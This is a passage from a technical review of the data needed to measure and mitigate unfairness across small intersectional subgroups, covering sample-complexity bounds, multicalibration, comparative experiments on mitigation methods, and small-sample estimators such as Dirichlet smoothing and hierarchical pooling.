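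A subgroup with share γ contributes about γ members for each person sampled, so the total is 2,120/γ. That is 212,000 people if the smallest subgroup has a 1% share and 2.1 million if it has a 0.1% share. The requirement is 1/γ times the size of the weighted one. (Dividing a weighted estimate by γ also divides its error by γ, which might suggest a factor of 1/γ². The actual factor is smaller because counts of rare events vary less.)

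The number of groups also affects the required total through γ. If K subgroups do not overlap, the smallest has a share of at most 1/K, so the total grows at least in proportion to K. Even if 1,024 subgroups were equally large, they would require 2.2 million people. Marginal groups, which are defined by a single attribute, can avoid this growth because they overlap. For example, ten attributes can each split the population in half, producing 20 groups that each contain half the population. For such groups, the amount of data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups.

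### Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy

Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, apply the same argument to bias in data. Their measure compares two datasets, such as a bank's training records and a census:

MSD = max over groups S of |share of S in the first dataset − share of S in the second|

The groups include partial combinations, so M yes-or-no attributes define at most 3^M of them. A union bound over these groups shows that, with 95% confidence, the true discrepancy exceeds the one in the samples by at most

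4 · √[(2M + ln 80) / (2N)]

where N is the size of the smaller sample. To bring this margin down to 5 points, the bank needs about 78,000 records from each source with ten attributes and 142,000 with twenty. The amount of data not quite doubles, while the maximum number of groups rises from 59,049 to 3.5 billion.

Total variation, an older distance, is half the sum of the differences in share over all 2^M full combinations. Its data requirement grows exponentially with the number of attributes, because many tiny differences can add up to a large one. Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy needs less data because differences that are tiny as a share of the population barely affect it. Suppose ten attributes divide a population into 1,024 equal subgroups, and the training data contain only people with an even number of "yes" values, spread evenly. Half of the subgroups are missing, and the total variation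 distance is 0.5. But every partial combination has exactly the right share, and each full combination is off by only 1/1,024, so the Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy is about 0.001.

The bank can also use the measure to audit decisions, by comparing the people it approved with the people it refused. For a group with share w_g and approval rate r_g, the discrepancy works out as

w_g · |r_g − r| / [r · (1 − r)]

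where r is the overall approval rate. This is the size-weighted measure of Kearns and colleagues multiplied by a constant. In the four-subgroup loan example, it gives 0.20 for white men and 0.008 for non-white women, whose approval rate is furthest from the average.

*humancompatible.detect* (Matilla, Němeček and colleagues, 2025) presents software that searches for the group with the largest discrepancy. In its invented example, approval rates are equal across races and across age bands, but the program identifies young people of the "Blue" race as disadvantaged, with a value of 0.111. This value is the difference between the group's share of the people refused and its share of those approved, not a difference in approval rates. If the classifier refuses everyone in the group, the group makes up 11.1% of the people refused and none of those approved.

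Matilla and colleagues note that US census data can define up to 5,772,124,799 protected subgroups. Under the union bound, only about 86,000 records from each source are enough to cover all of them with a 5-point margin. But a group with a 4% share could be absent from the training data and still have a discrepancy smaller than that margin.

### Multi-group learning

Training a model with a guarantee for each group is harder than measuring a fixed one, because the sample also has to identify a good model among many candidates. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, formalised the goal. The bank specifies a collection of groups, which may overlap, and a class of candidate models. It wants a single predictor f such that, for every group g,

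error of f on g ≤ lowest error on g of any model in the class + ε

The best model can be different for each group. If the best linear model for older Black women misclassifies 25% of them, and the best one for young white men misclassifies 10%, then f's error rate must be at most 25% + ε for the first group and 10% + ε for the second. This prevents the bank from sacrificing one group's accuracy to improve another's, but it does not make their error rates equal. The guarantee also depends on the class of models. Rothblum and Yona warn that someone who wants to discriminate could pick a class with no good model for a particular group, or delete the features that define the group.

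If groups do not overlap, the bank can use each group's best model. But a Black woman belongs to both the group of women and the group of Black applicants, and the two groups' best models may make different predictions for her. For ordinary error rates, one predictor can always be best for both groups, since predicting each person's more likely outcome minimises the error in every group at once. Rothblum and Yona cite a proof that such a predictor may not exist when minimising the average of the false positive and false negative rates.

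Their method is mainly of theoretical interest, and its guarantee covers only groups with a share of at least γ. The amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and of the number of models, but in proportion to 1/γ. It also grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/δ, where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, so reducing that probability from 10% to 1% takes at least 10,000 times as much data.

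### A guarantee that depends on group size

In *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups*, Deng and Hsu (2024) drop the minimum share and let the guarantee weaken as groups get smaller. Their groups must be nested, meaning any two either share no members or one contains the other. If the bank splits applicants by race, then gender, then age, the groups form a tree with everyone at the top and the 40 intersectional subgroups at the bottom. The tree has 1 + 5 + 10 + 40 = 56 groups. It leaves out groups such as all women, because that group only partly overlaps with each race.

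The algorithm works down the tree:

1. Train a model on everyone.
2. For the next group down, train a model on its members alone. Compare its error on those members with the error of the model that the larger group above uses.
3. If the group's own model is better by more than a set margin, use it for the group. Otherwise, keep the larger group's model.
4. Repeat for every group. A new applicant gets the model of the smallest group they belong to.

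The margin is

18 · √[(2 · ln(number of groups × number of models) + ln(8/δ)) / n_g]

where n_g is the number of group members in the training data. Deng and Hsu prove that with probability 1 − δ, every group's error is within twice this margin of the best achievable in the class.

With 56 groups, 1,000 candidate models and δ = 5%, the guarantee provides no useful bound on error for a group with fewer than about 35,000 members, because twice the margin exceeds 100%. Guaranteeing an error within 10 percentage points of the best requires 3.5 million members in the group. For groups with fewer than about 8,700 members, the margin exceeds 100%, so the algorithm would never choose the group's own model. Multiplying the number of groups by 100 raises these requirements by only 34%, but halving a group's share of the data doubles the total sample needed.

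Such constants come from worst-case proofs, and practical results are much better. Deng and Hsu tested the algorithm on 12 sets of US census data, with groups defined by attributes such as race, sex and age. On each group's held-out data, its error was consistently about the same as or lower than the errors of both a single model for everyone and a model trained on that group alone. The improvement was largest for simple models, such as shallow decision trees, and small for random forests. But they chose these datasets partly because the intersections had substantial data, so the results are little evidence of how the algorithm performs on subgroups with tens of members.

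Tosh and Hsu had already achieved the same dependence on group size for overlapping groups in 2022. According to Deng and Hsu, that method's output is a random mixture of as many predictors as there are training examples, and a practical implementation may not exist. A simpler method called Prepend has a weaker guarantee:

∛[ln(number of groups × number of models) / (γ · n_g)]

Here γ is the smallest group's share, so adding one tiny group weakens the guarantee for all the others. On census data on California incomes, Prepend relied more on models for small groups and did worse than the tree on many groups, probably because of overfitting.

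The bank could also train a separate model for each of the 40 subgroups. If the subgroups are equally large, the bound on the extra error for the whole population is about 6 times (√40) the bound for one shared model. The tree avoids this looser bound for large groups, but for a subgroup at the bottom of the tree, its proven guarantee is no better than that of a model trained on the subgroup alone.

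### Even perfect models need data from each group

Many of these results use the VC dimension, d, to measure the flexibility of a class of models. This dimension is the largest number of people for whom the class can produce every possible pattern of approvals and refusals. The rule "approve if income is above a threshold" has d = 1, because no threshold approves the poorer of two people and refuses the richer. Linear models with 99 features have d = 100.

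Bergam, Deng and Hsu (2026), in *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning*, prove the tightest bounds so far. In the most favourable case, every group has some model in the class that makes no mistakes about its members. If the bank chooses a group before seeing the data, the expected fraction of all people who belong to the group and receive a wrong prediction is at most d/n. With d = 10 and 10,000 people, this is 0.1%. Dividing by the group's share gives a bound on the error rate within the group, which is 33% for a subgroup of 30 people. Covering every group at once, including one that an auditor picks after seeing the data, adds a term proportional to (log n)/n, which shrinks slightly more slowly than d/n as the sample grows.

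Serving overlapping groups together can also raise their error rates. *The price of multi-group transductive learning* (Bergam, Deng and Hsu, 2026) shows that, in the same favourable case, this multiplies a group's achievable error rate by at most a power of log n, however many groups there are. That bound relies on random sampling. In a related problem, the bank has a fixed list of n people and predicts one person's outcome from everyone else's. The penalty can then grow in proportion to the number of groups, up to about √n. With 5,000 people and 100 overlapping groups, some group's error rate could be about 50 times what it would be if the model served only that group. Groups that do not overlap, such as the 40 intersectional subgroups, cause no penalty.

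### Sampling each group on demand

An organisation can often learn with much less data if it can recruit more people from any group it chooses. In multi-distribution learning, each of k groups is a separate source of examples, and the goal is to bring the error of the worst-off group within ε of the lowest worst-group error that any single model in the class can achieve. This benchmark is weaker than the one in multi-group learning because, if no single model suits every group, the best compromise may be poor for some of them.

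Zhang, Zhan and colleagues proved in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) that about (d + k)/ε² examples are enough, which matches the known minimum apart from logarithmic factors. Peng independently proved nearly the same result in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023). Training k separate models to the same accuracy takes about dk/ε² examples. The table uses d = 100 and ε = 0.05, and ignores constants and logarithms.

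| Groups | One shared procedure | Per group | Separate models | Per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,800 | 20,400 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| 40 | 56,000 | 1,400 | 1.6 million | 40,000 |
| 2,592 | 1.1 million | 415 | 104 million | 40,000 |

The groups share the d/ε² examples needed to find a good model. Each group also needs about 1/ε² examples of its own, or 400 at ε = 0.05, which is roughly what it takes to check that a model works for that group. Examples from other groups can't replace these. For a group with 30 members, the smallest ε the data can support is about 1/√30, or 18 percentage points.

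The method adjusts group weights in much the same way as training for the worst-off group, but it also draws new examples based on what it has learned so far. Zhang and colleagues explain that drawing an equal number from every group in advance can lose the saving in sample size, because nobody yet knows which groups will be difficult. A bank with a fixed set of past loans cannot draw new examples on demand.

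The result is a randomized classifier. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, finding a single deterministic model from the class takes at least about dk/ε² examples, as many as training separate models. The bank therefore has to accept the randomness or risk needing that many examples.

Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, found another limit. They assume that one classifier is best for all groups and that each person's outcome contradicts it with a probability safely below one half. With a single group, this assumption reduces the requirement from about d/ε² to d/ε. It would be natural to hope for (d + k)/ε with k groups, but Hanashiro and colleagues proved that the requirement is at least about

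d/ε + k · min(1/ε², d/ε)

The second term is the number of examples needed to check the model's error rate in each group. If 25% of outcomes are unpredictable, the bank has to distinguish a 25% error rate from a 30% one in every group, which takes about 1/ε² examples per group unless it learns a separate model for each. With 40 groups, d = 100 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives 18,000 examples, compared with 2,800 for the hoped-for rate and 80,000 for separate models. When d is below about 1/ε (20 here), learning the groups together saves no examples.

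If the goal is to match each group's lowest possible error, and the bank doesn't know those error rates, the minimum number of examples rises by about k√d/ε, which is 8,000 here. All of this assumes that the same classifier is best for every group. Hanashiro and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when each group needs a different classifier, the bank may have to learn each one separately.

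### Multicalibration

Ordinary calibration needs about 1/ε² examples, because a bank can achieve it by giving every applicant the average repayment rate as their score. That score is useless for choosing between applicants. Multicalibration can rule out this shortcut by also requiring calibration within each group. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (April 2026) proves that multicalibration needs about 1/ε³ examples.

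| Permitted error (ε) | Ordinary calibration | Multicalibration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 8,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

These figures ignore constants and logarithms. The proof constructs a population with about 1/ε types of people, whose probability of the outcome rises in small steps from one type to the next. It also constructs groups for which a score can be multicalibrated only if it gets nearly all the steps right. Estimating each step accurately takes about 1/ε² examples, so estimating all of them takes about 1/ε³. The best earlier methods already achieved this rate, while the original 2018 algorithm needed about 1/ε⁷ by the same measure of error. The new result was the lower limit, which applies even to randomized scores.

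The result holds only if the number of groups can grow as ε gets smaller, although slow growth is enough. If the collection of groups is fixed, the bank can instead put people who belong to exactly the same groups into one cell and assign them all the cell's average outcome. G groups create at most 2^G cells, so this method takes at most about 2^G/ε² examples. At ε = 0.01, it needs fewer examples than the general rate for up to six arbitrary groups. It can also work for many more groups if they overlap in a regular way. The 89 groups defined by race, gender and age in the loan example create only 40 cells, which would require about 400,000 examples.

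Predicting several properties at once takes more training data. A hospital might want to predict a patient's expected length of stay, how much it could vary, and how likely a very long stay is. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, show that predicting the mean and variance together takes about 1/ε⁴ examples, and adding skewness raises this to 1/ε⁵. The number of groups adds only a separate term, ln(number of groups)/ε². At ε = 0.1, protecting a million groups adds about 1,400 examples to the 10,000 needed for the mean and variance.

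The other condition is that errors are weighted by group share, which also explains why a million groups can add so little to the data required. A weighted error of ε allows an error of up to ε/γ within a group of share γ. To guarantee a calibration error of at most 5 points within a group with a 1% share, the bank would need to set ε to 0.0005, which makes 1/ε³ equal to 8 billion. Calibrating scores for that group alone would take about 400 of its members, or 40,000 people in a proportional sample, but the bank could be giving everyone in the group the same score.

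## What comparative experiments show

Most methods need far less data in practice than worst-case proofs require. Experiments that run several methods on the same records give a more realistic picture. In these experiments, correcting for combinations of attributes generally works better than correcting for one attribute at a time, but most of the experiments involve subgroups with hundreds or thousands of members.

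### Marginal and subgroup mitigation in two hospitals

Lett and colleagues measured how much a hospital gains by protecting subgroups instead of marginal groups. They used records from two Boston emergency departments, covering 160,016 visits to an adult department from 2011 to 2019 and 22,222 visits to a children's hospital in the summer of 2019. Their models predicted early in each visit whether the hospital would admit the patient, so that staff could start looking for a bed. About 30% of the adult visits and 16% of the children's visits ended in admission.

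Lett and colleagues compared models with no mitigation, models corrected for race, ethnicity and gender as marginal groups, and models corrected for combinations of these attributes. They repeated each comparison 100 times, each time randomly splitting the visits into halves for training and testing.

Multicalibration, applied to the finished scores to improve calibration, ignored groups that made up less than 0.1% of the sample. That threshold was about 80 visits in the training half of the adult data and 11 in the training half of the children's data.

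To reduce missed admissions, they used fairness-oriented multiobjective optimization (FOMO), a training method from *Optimizing fairness tradeoffs in machine learning with multiobjective meta-models* (La Cava, 2023). FOMO treats error and disparity as separate objectives instead of adding them together. It trains models with many different sets of weights on the training records and keeps every model that no other model beats on both objectives. Suppose three models have balanced accuracies of 80%, 78% and 77%, and their highest subgroup false negative rates are 30%, 20% and 25%. FOMO discards the third model, because the second is better on both counts, and leaves the user to choose between the other two. According to its page on PyPI, the Python package index, FOMO is compatible with any standard model that accepts weights on its training records.

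In the hospital study, FOMO's two objectives were overall balanced accuracy and the highest false negative rate in any protected group. The second objective, like training for the worst-off group, removes one incentive to level down.

| Average over subgroups | No mitigation | Marginal groups | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, adults | 0.083 | 0.074 (−11%) | 0.065 (−22%) |
| Calibration error, children | 0.111 | 0.086 (−23%) | 0.080 (−28%) |
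| False negative rate, adults | 14.2% | 13.2% (−7%) | 12.5% (−12%) |

In the children's data, subgroup mitigation lowered the false negative rate from 10.8% to 10.2%. (The paper gives the reduction for adults as both 11.9% and 11.3%, but its published rates imply 12%.)

Protecting subgroups helped, but marginal mitigation alone achieved half of the improvement in adult calibration, about 80% of the improvement in children's calibration and about 60% of the improvement in adult false negatives. Mitigation reduced predictive performance only slightly. AUROC stayed within 0.01 of its original value, though FOMO lowered precision somewhat in the children's data at thresholds where the model flags few patients.

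The evidence for the smallest subgroups is much weaker. American Indian and Alaska Native men account for 0.1% of the adult visits, or about 160. Their calibration error was 0.119 with marginal mitigation (95% interval 0.060 to 0.163) and 0.097 with subgroup mitigation (0.033 to 0.159), and these intervals largely overlap. A test half contains about 80 of these visits. If they fell evenly into ten score bins, each bin would hold only eight visits, and even perfectly calibrated scores would show an average error of about 0.11. The measured error could therefore be mostly noise.

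The false negative rate for these men fell from 21.8% to 20.6%. If these men were admitted at the 36% rate for American Indian and Alaska Native patients of both genders, a test set made up of half the data would include about 28 admitted men. One patient would then change the false negative rate by about 3.5 points, three times the reported improvement. The children's data had only 28 visits by American Indian and Alaska Native patients, 11 of which led to admission. For the non-Hispanic boys among them, the false negative rate fell from 13.4% to 10.3%, but both intervals ran from 0% to about 30%.

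Lett and colleagues still report p-values of 0.02 for both of these reductions in false negatives. Their test compares the methods across the 100 random splits of the same visits, so running 1,000 splits could lower the p-value further without adding any patients. A low p-value therefore shows that the difference persists when those visits are reshuffled, but not that it would hold among new patients.

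The results for larger subgroups are more convincing. Asian patients made almost 6,000 adult visits, and calibration error for Asian men fell from 0.091 with marginal mitigation to 0.062 with subgroup mitigation.

### Eleven methods on four subgroups

The earlier benchmark by Chen and colleagues covers more methods but fewer subgroups. It tests 11 methods with four kinds of model on five datasets, each with two protected attributes. For each combination, it averages results over 20 random splits and measures disparities in approval rates, in true positive rates, and in true and false positive rates together.

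The table shows how often correcting for one attribute made the model less fair on the other, how often correcting for both together narrowed the largest gap between subgroups, and how correcting for both changed accuracy.

| Method | Harmed the other attribute | Narrowed the subgroup gap | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAAT | 29.2% | 98.3% | −0.3 |
| FairMask | 50.0% | 93.3% | −0.3 |
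| Reweighting | 49.2% | 90.0% | −0.1 |
| Equalized-odds post-processing | 22.5% | 85.0% | −1.2 |
| Prejudice remover (a training penalty) | 70.8% | 75.0% | −1.4 |
| Disparate impact remover | 54.2% | 68.3% | −0.8 |
| Calibrated equalized odds | 37.5% | 61.7% | −0.5 |
| Fair-SMOTE | 88.3% | 56.7% | −4.4 |
| Adversary | 64.2% | 36.7% | 0.0 |
| Meta fair classifier (in-processing) | 81.7% | 28.3% | −7.9 |
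| Reject option classification | 85.0% | 6.7% | −5.1 |

MAAT trains one model for accuracy and a separate fairness model for each protected attribute, then combines their predictions. FairMask predicts each person's protected attributes from their other features and gives the classifier the predicted values instead of the real ones.

When reject option classification corrects for sex, it widens the racial gap. The method changes borderline decisions, and white women and non-white men are often borderline because each group is privileged on one attribute and unprivileged on the other. The correction gives more favourable decisions to white women and fewer to non-white men.

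Chen and colleagues also found less harm to fairness for the other attribute in datasets where membership of the two privileged groups was more positively correlated. But the correlations ranged only from −0.07 to 0.10, so all the pairs of attributes were nearly independent.

Measuring only accuracy can greatly understate how much mitigation worsens a model's predictions. In four of the five datasets, more than 75% of people have the same outcome, so a model can stay accurate by predicting that outcome more often. The prejudice remover lost 1.6% of its accuracy but 10.4% of its F1 score, a measure that falls when a model misses many people with the rarer outcome. On average, correcting for two attributes instead of one raised the loss in accuracy only slightly, from 2.1% to 2.4%, but roughly doubled the loss in F1 score, from 0.8% to 1.7%.

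A method may also narrow the gap only by making predictions less informative. To check this, Chen and colleagues compared each method with a crude baseline that replaces a growing share of the model's predictions with the most common outcome. On average, the 11 methods achieved a better trade-off between fairness and performance than the baseline in only 52.4% of cases. MAAT, FairMask and reweighting did so in 77% to 81%.

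Two attributes with two values each make only four subgroups, which barely tests how methods handle small groups. In the Adult census data, the smallest of the four is non-white women. They make up about 6.5% of the training set, so a test set of the size Chen and colleagues used would include roughly 960 of them. The high success rate of reweighting is therefore good evidence that it works for large subgroups, but little evidence that it would work for a subgroup of ten people with one positive outcome.

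### Voting copies and altered records

Two newer methods report larger improvements on mostly the same datasets. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Drives Fairness*, introduced FairHOME, which requires no retraining:

1. Copy the person's record once for every other combination of protected attributes. A non-white woman gets three copies, as a white woman, a white man and a non-white man.
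2. Run the original record and all the copies through the existing classifier.
3. Take a majority vote. A tie counts as a favourable decision.

Two people who differ only in their protected attributes have the same set of records, so they always get the same decision. The method removes the classifier's direct use of race and gender, but not its use of other features that predict them. It also doesn't need outcomes from the subgroup to estimate a correction. If the classifier learned a strange rule from ten members of a subgroup, that rule affects only one vote.

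The tests covered six datasets and four kinds of model. FairHOME reduced disparity in 139 of 144 comparisons. Its average reduction was 47.5%, compared with about 38% for FairMask, the best of the seven other methods. Measures of predictive performance fell by 0.1% to 2.7% on average. The results varied by dataset. With logistic regression on the Adult dataset, the largest gap in true positive rates fell from 32 points to 7. With a random forest on credit card data, the largest gap in the rate of favourable decisions did not shrink.

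These tests come slightly closer to covering small groups. The COMPAS data had three protected attributes, and the German Credit data had only 1,000 people, or an average of 250 in each of four subgroups. On COMPAS, the largest gap in favourable decisions under logistic regression fell from 51 points to 27, a big improvement that still left a large disparity.

Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, propose correlation tuning, which alters the protected attributes in the training data. If men have favourable outcomes more often than women, the method picks some men with favourable outcomes at random and records them as women. It stops when gender and outcome are uncorrelated. The number of records to change is

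(favourable men × unfavourable women − unfavourable men × favourable women) / all unfavourable people

If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women have favourable outcomes, the number to shift is (60 · 60 − 40 · 40)/100 = 20. The altered data have 20 fewer men with favourable outcomes and 20 more women with them. This leaves favourable outcomes for 40 of 80 men and 60 of 120 women, so both rates are 50%.

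For a second attribute, the method repeats the process on the altered data. Changing someone's recorded race doesn't change their recorded gender or outcome, so correcting for race doesn't undo an earlier correction for gender in the training data. In the gerrymandering example, however, race and gender are each already uncorrelated with the outcome, so this version would change nothing. A second version searches for the number of changes that gives the best combination of predictive performance and fairness between subgroups.

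In a small subgroup, altered records can outnumber real ones among the favourable outcomes. Suppose 297 of 990 men and one of ten women have a favourable outcome. The formula gives 2.8, so the method records about three men as women. Three of the four people recorded as women with favourable outcomes are then men, and a model may learn to associate women's success with patterns found in men.

Xiao and colleagues report that, across five datasets and six kinds of model, correlation tuning reduced the largest gap between subgroups by 50.3% for favourable decisions and 29.5% for true positive rates. The corresponding figures for FairHOME are 40.7% and 47.8%, but the two studies used different mixes of datasets and models, and neither tested the other's method. Each dataset in the correlation tuning study had two protected attributes, so that study also tested only four subgroups per dataset.

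### Combining several methods

A hospital could also apply several methods in sequence, such as reweighting the data, training with a fairness constraint and then adjusting thresholds. *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) presents a toolkit for testing such combinations for subgroups defined by race and gender.

The first experiments used synthetic patient data. Each dataset contained one deliberate source of bias, such as distorted outcomes in one group, that a particular method was meant to correct. Single methods narrowed the equalized-odds gap between subgroups by an average of 1.8 points and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Combinations of methods narrowed the gap by an average of 3.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.1 points.

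The results were much worse when the models used real records from people with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, to predict who would have a stroke within two years.

| Stroke prediction | Single methods | Combined methods |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that narrowed the equalized-odds gap | 22.3% | 26.2% |
| Runs that narrowed the gap in positive predictions | 27.4% | 26.2% |
| Average change in the equalized-odds gap | 7 points wider | 16 points wider |
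| Average change in AUROC | −0.011 | −0.048 |

Most attempts at mitigation failed to narrow the gaps, possibly because the training and test patients were very different. The 8,777 training patients came from six states, 9% of them were Black, and 7% had a stroke. The 2,383 test patients came from five other states and a later period, 28% of them were Black, and 15% had a stroke. This is a realistic test of using a model in a new region, but it makes it hard to tell whether the gaps remained because mitigation failed or because the population changed.

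The small number of strokes among Black patients may be another reason. If they had strokes at the overall rate, the training data contained only about 57 such cases, or fewer than 30 each for Black men and Black women, and a correction estimated from so few cases could easily be wrong.

One combination, reweighting followed by an ensemble trained on balanced samples, narrowed a random forest's equalized-odds gap from 6.3 points to 1.4 with essentially no change in accuracy. But Souligne and colleagues picked this result from many runs, and the best of many runs tends to be partly lucky. The test set probably included about 50 strokes in each Black subgroup, which gives each true positive rate a standard error of up to 7 points, though comparing two models on the same patients removes some of this error. For another highlighted combination, which used a support vector machine, the reduction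 is 36 points in one table, but the original gap in another table implies only 3.6.

*CIFA* (2026) compared several methods for image classifiers on face datasets, with groups defined by demographics and the context of the photograph. Here, too, no method was consistently best, and the best one changed with the dataset and the model. On one dataset, weighting the groups raised the worst group's accuracy from 65.9% to 74.2%. Training for the worst-off group narrowed the gap between overall and worst-group accuracy the most, from 26.4 points to 16.7. These results cover only groups that *CIFA* classifies as reliable.

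Comparing results across separate studies is harder still. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, concludes that the literature supports several kinds of mitigation but does not allow a numerical ranking, because studies use different patients and outcome measures. Evidence from actual use is also scarce. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) examined 467 papers, all of which relied on retrospective data. Two thirds used only public datasets.

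### A result that depended on two patients

*Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* (Yata, Jena and colleagues, 2026) compared logistic regression with a neural network that had an adversary for age, using records of 768 women of Pima heritage. It measured recall, also called the true positive rate. The main test set had 154 patients, including 13 over the age of 50, only nine of whom were positive cases.

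| Age group | Patients with diabetes | Found by logistic regression | Found with the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 16 | 10 (63%) | 9 (56%) |
| 30 to 50 | 29 | 19 (66%) | 19 (66%) |
| Over 50 | 9 | 5 (56%) | 7 (78%) |

Recall for the oldest group rose by 22 points because the second model detected two more patients in that group. The largest recall gap between age groups still grew, from 10 points to 22, because the oldest group overtook the others and the second model detected one fewer patient in the youngest group.

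Yata and colleagues then repeated the experiment with five other random splits. The adversary narrowed the gap in three, widened it in one and made no difference in the fifth. The average gap fell from 33 points to 30, but its standard deviation across splits was about 27 points.

On the main split, patients over 50 had the lowest recall under logistic regression. Averaged over the five other splits, they had the highest, at 74%, compared with 57% for the middle age group and 45% for the youngest. A hospital that relied on the main split would have tried to help the group that the model probably served best.

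The study has two further weaknesses. Yata and colleagues chose the strength of the adversary by checking recall on the main test set, so information from the test patients leaked into the design of the model. They acknowledge this and call the results exploratory. They also compared a neural network trained with the adversary to a simpler kind of model, so any difference could come from the network rather than the adversary. A network with the adversary switched off would have been a better comparison. Their search for the best strength included one, and it had the highest recall of all the settings, but the study does not report its recall by age.

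Repeated splits show how much the result varies, but they cannot make it more reliable because they all draw on the same 81 patients over 50.

### Experiments with deliberately small training groups

A better design trains the method on little data and evaluates it on a lot. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* does this with the Adult data, training on a tenth of the records (4,522 people) and testing on the rest. The 228 subgroups average 20 people in the training data, of whom only five have a high income. In the test data they average about 180 people, including about 44 with a high income.

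The paper's own method, SAFER, applies a small penalty to every subgroup during training, and otherwise penalises a subgroup's disparity only if it is statistically significant. The experiment tests which methods can halve the average significant excess in true positive rates, and how much doing so increases log loss. Log loss measures the quality of predicted probabilities, and lower values are better.

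| Method | Log loss after halving the significant excess |
|---|---|
| SAFER | 0.383 |
| Penalty on every disparity | 0.411 |
| FAIRRET, two versions of another penalty | 0.427 and 0.462 |
| Adversary, reductions method, prejudice remover | target not reached |

One of the three methods that never reached the target is the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues, which generally matched or outperformed reweighting on groups with thousands of members. The three methods did not all use the same kind of model as SAFER, so comparing SAFER with them is less exact than comparing it with the other penalties.

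A second test used the German Credit data, with 500 people for training and 32 subgroups. Almost none of the disparities in true positive rates were statistically significant. SAFER kept the log loss at about 0.53, the same as ordinary training. Without SAFER's significance requirement, a strong penalty on these disparities, which were mostly noise, raised the log loss to 0.69, the same as giving everyone a 50% chance.

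This is the clearest evidence so far that standard mitigation can fail when subgroups have tens of members. It is weaker evidence that SAFER makes models fairer, because the measure of success counts only statistically significant disparities, the kind SAFER targets.

Researchers could test small subgroups more directly by shrinking a large one. The Adult training set has 2,129 non-white women, so they could train each method with only 30 of them, test it on the other 2,099, and repeat with different sets of 30. The approval rate in each test would have a standard error of about 1 point, compared with 9 points for a test on 30 people. This would show how well each method works when a subgroup has little training data. The results might not apply to a subgroup that really has only 30 members, because its outcomes may follow a different pattern from those of non-white women in a census.

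## Estimating fairness for subgroups with few members

An auditor who can find only five members of a subgroup can still choose how to estimate its approval rate. The raw rate uses only those five decisions. Every alternative adds an assumption, and with so few people, that assumption can affect the estimate more than the data does.

### Smoothing with a Dirichlet prior

If a bank refuses all five members, the raw approval rate is 0% and the differential fairness score, ε, is infinite. The simplest repair is to put a Dirichlet prior on the rates. A Dirichlet distribution assigns probabilities to sets of shares that add up to 1, such as the shares of people approved and refused. With the symmetric version that Foulds and colleagues use as a baseline, the estimate becomes

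(N_y + α) / (N + |Y| · α)

where N is the number of members, N_y is the number who received outcome y, |Y| is the number of possible outcomes and α is a constant that the auditor chooses. For loans, this amounts to adding α imaginary approvals and α imaginary refusals. With α = 1 and no approvals among five people, the estimate is 1/7, or 14%.

The table compares this subgroup with a large group that has an approval rate of 40%.

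| α | Estimate for 0 of 5 | ε | Estimate for 0 of 50 | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2% | 5.3 | 0.02% | 7.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 3.0 | 0.2% | 5.3 |
| 1 | 14% | 1.0 | 1.9% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 40% | 0 | 14% | 1.0 |

The same five refusals are compatible with perfect fairness or with a 200-fold difference in approval rates, depending on the constant α. The result is clearer with fifty refusals, but it still depends heavily on α.

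A credible interval is better than a single number because it shows how uncertain the estimate is. It is the range that contains the true rate with a stated probability if the prior is right. For 0 of 5 with α = 1, the 95% interval runs from 0.4% to 46%.

The symmetric prior also pulls every estimate towards 50%. If the bank approves only 5% of all applicants, an estimate of 14% makes a subgroup with no approvals look favoured. Giving the imaginary people the overall approval rate avoids this, and is a simple way to borrow information from other groups.

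### Partial pooling

Partial pooling combines a subgroup's own rate with data from related groups, and gives the subgroup's own data more weight as they accumulate. *MESD* (2026), which proposes a measure of whether a model's explanations are equally stable across subgroups, uses a basic version:

estimate = n/(n + λ) · (subgroup's own average) + λ/(n + λ) · (wider average)

Here n is the subgroup's size, and the wider average covers everyone with the same true outcome. A reasonable value for λ is the variance of a single decision divided by the variance of true rates across subgroups. If the overall approval rate is 40% and subgroups' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, λ is 0.24/0.01 = 24. A subgroup's own data then get 17% of the weight if the subgroup has five members and 68% if it has fifty.

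Foulds and colleagues replace the wider average with a prediction based on the subgroup's attributes. Their hierarchical logistic regression works with log odds, the logarithm of the chance of approval divided by the chance of refusal:

log odds for subgroup g = c + effect of race + effect of gender + u_g

The term u_g is the subgroup's departure from the sum of its attributes' effects. The model assumes that these departures are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and it estimates σ from all the subgroups together. The closer the subgroups lie to their sums, the smaller σ is and the more the model pools, so it takes more data to move a subgroup's estimate away from its sum.

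Foulds and colleagues tested this with sparse data by estimating fairness from 1% of the Adult and COMPAS records and comparing the results with estimates from the full datasets. The table shows the average error in ε and in the size-weighted measure.

| Estimator | ε, Adult | ε, COMPAS | Size-weighted, Adult | Size-weighted, COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rates | 2.11 | 0.54 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
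| Dirichlet smoothing | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.019 | 0.022 |
| Logistic regression without departures | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| Hierarchical logistic regression | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.011 | 0.015 |

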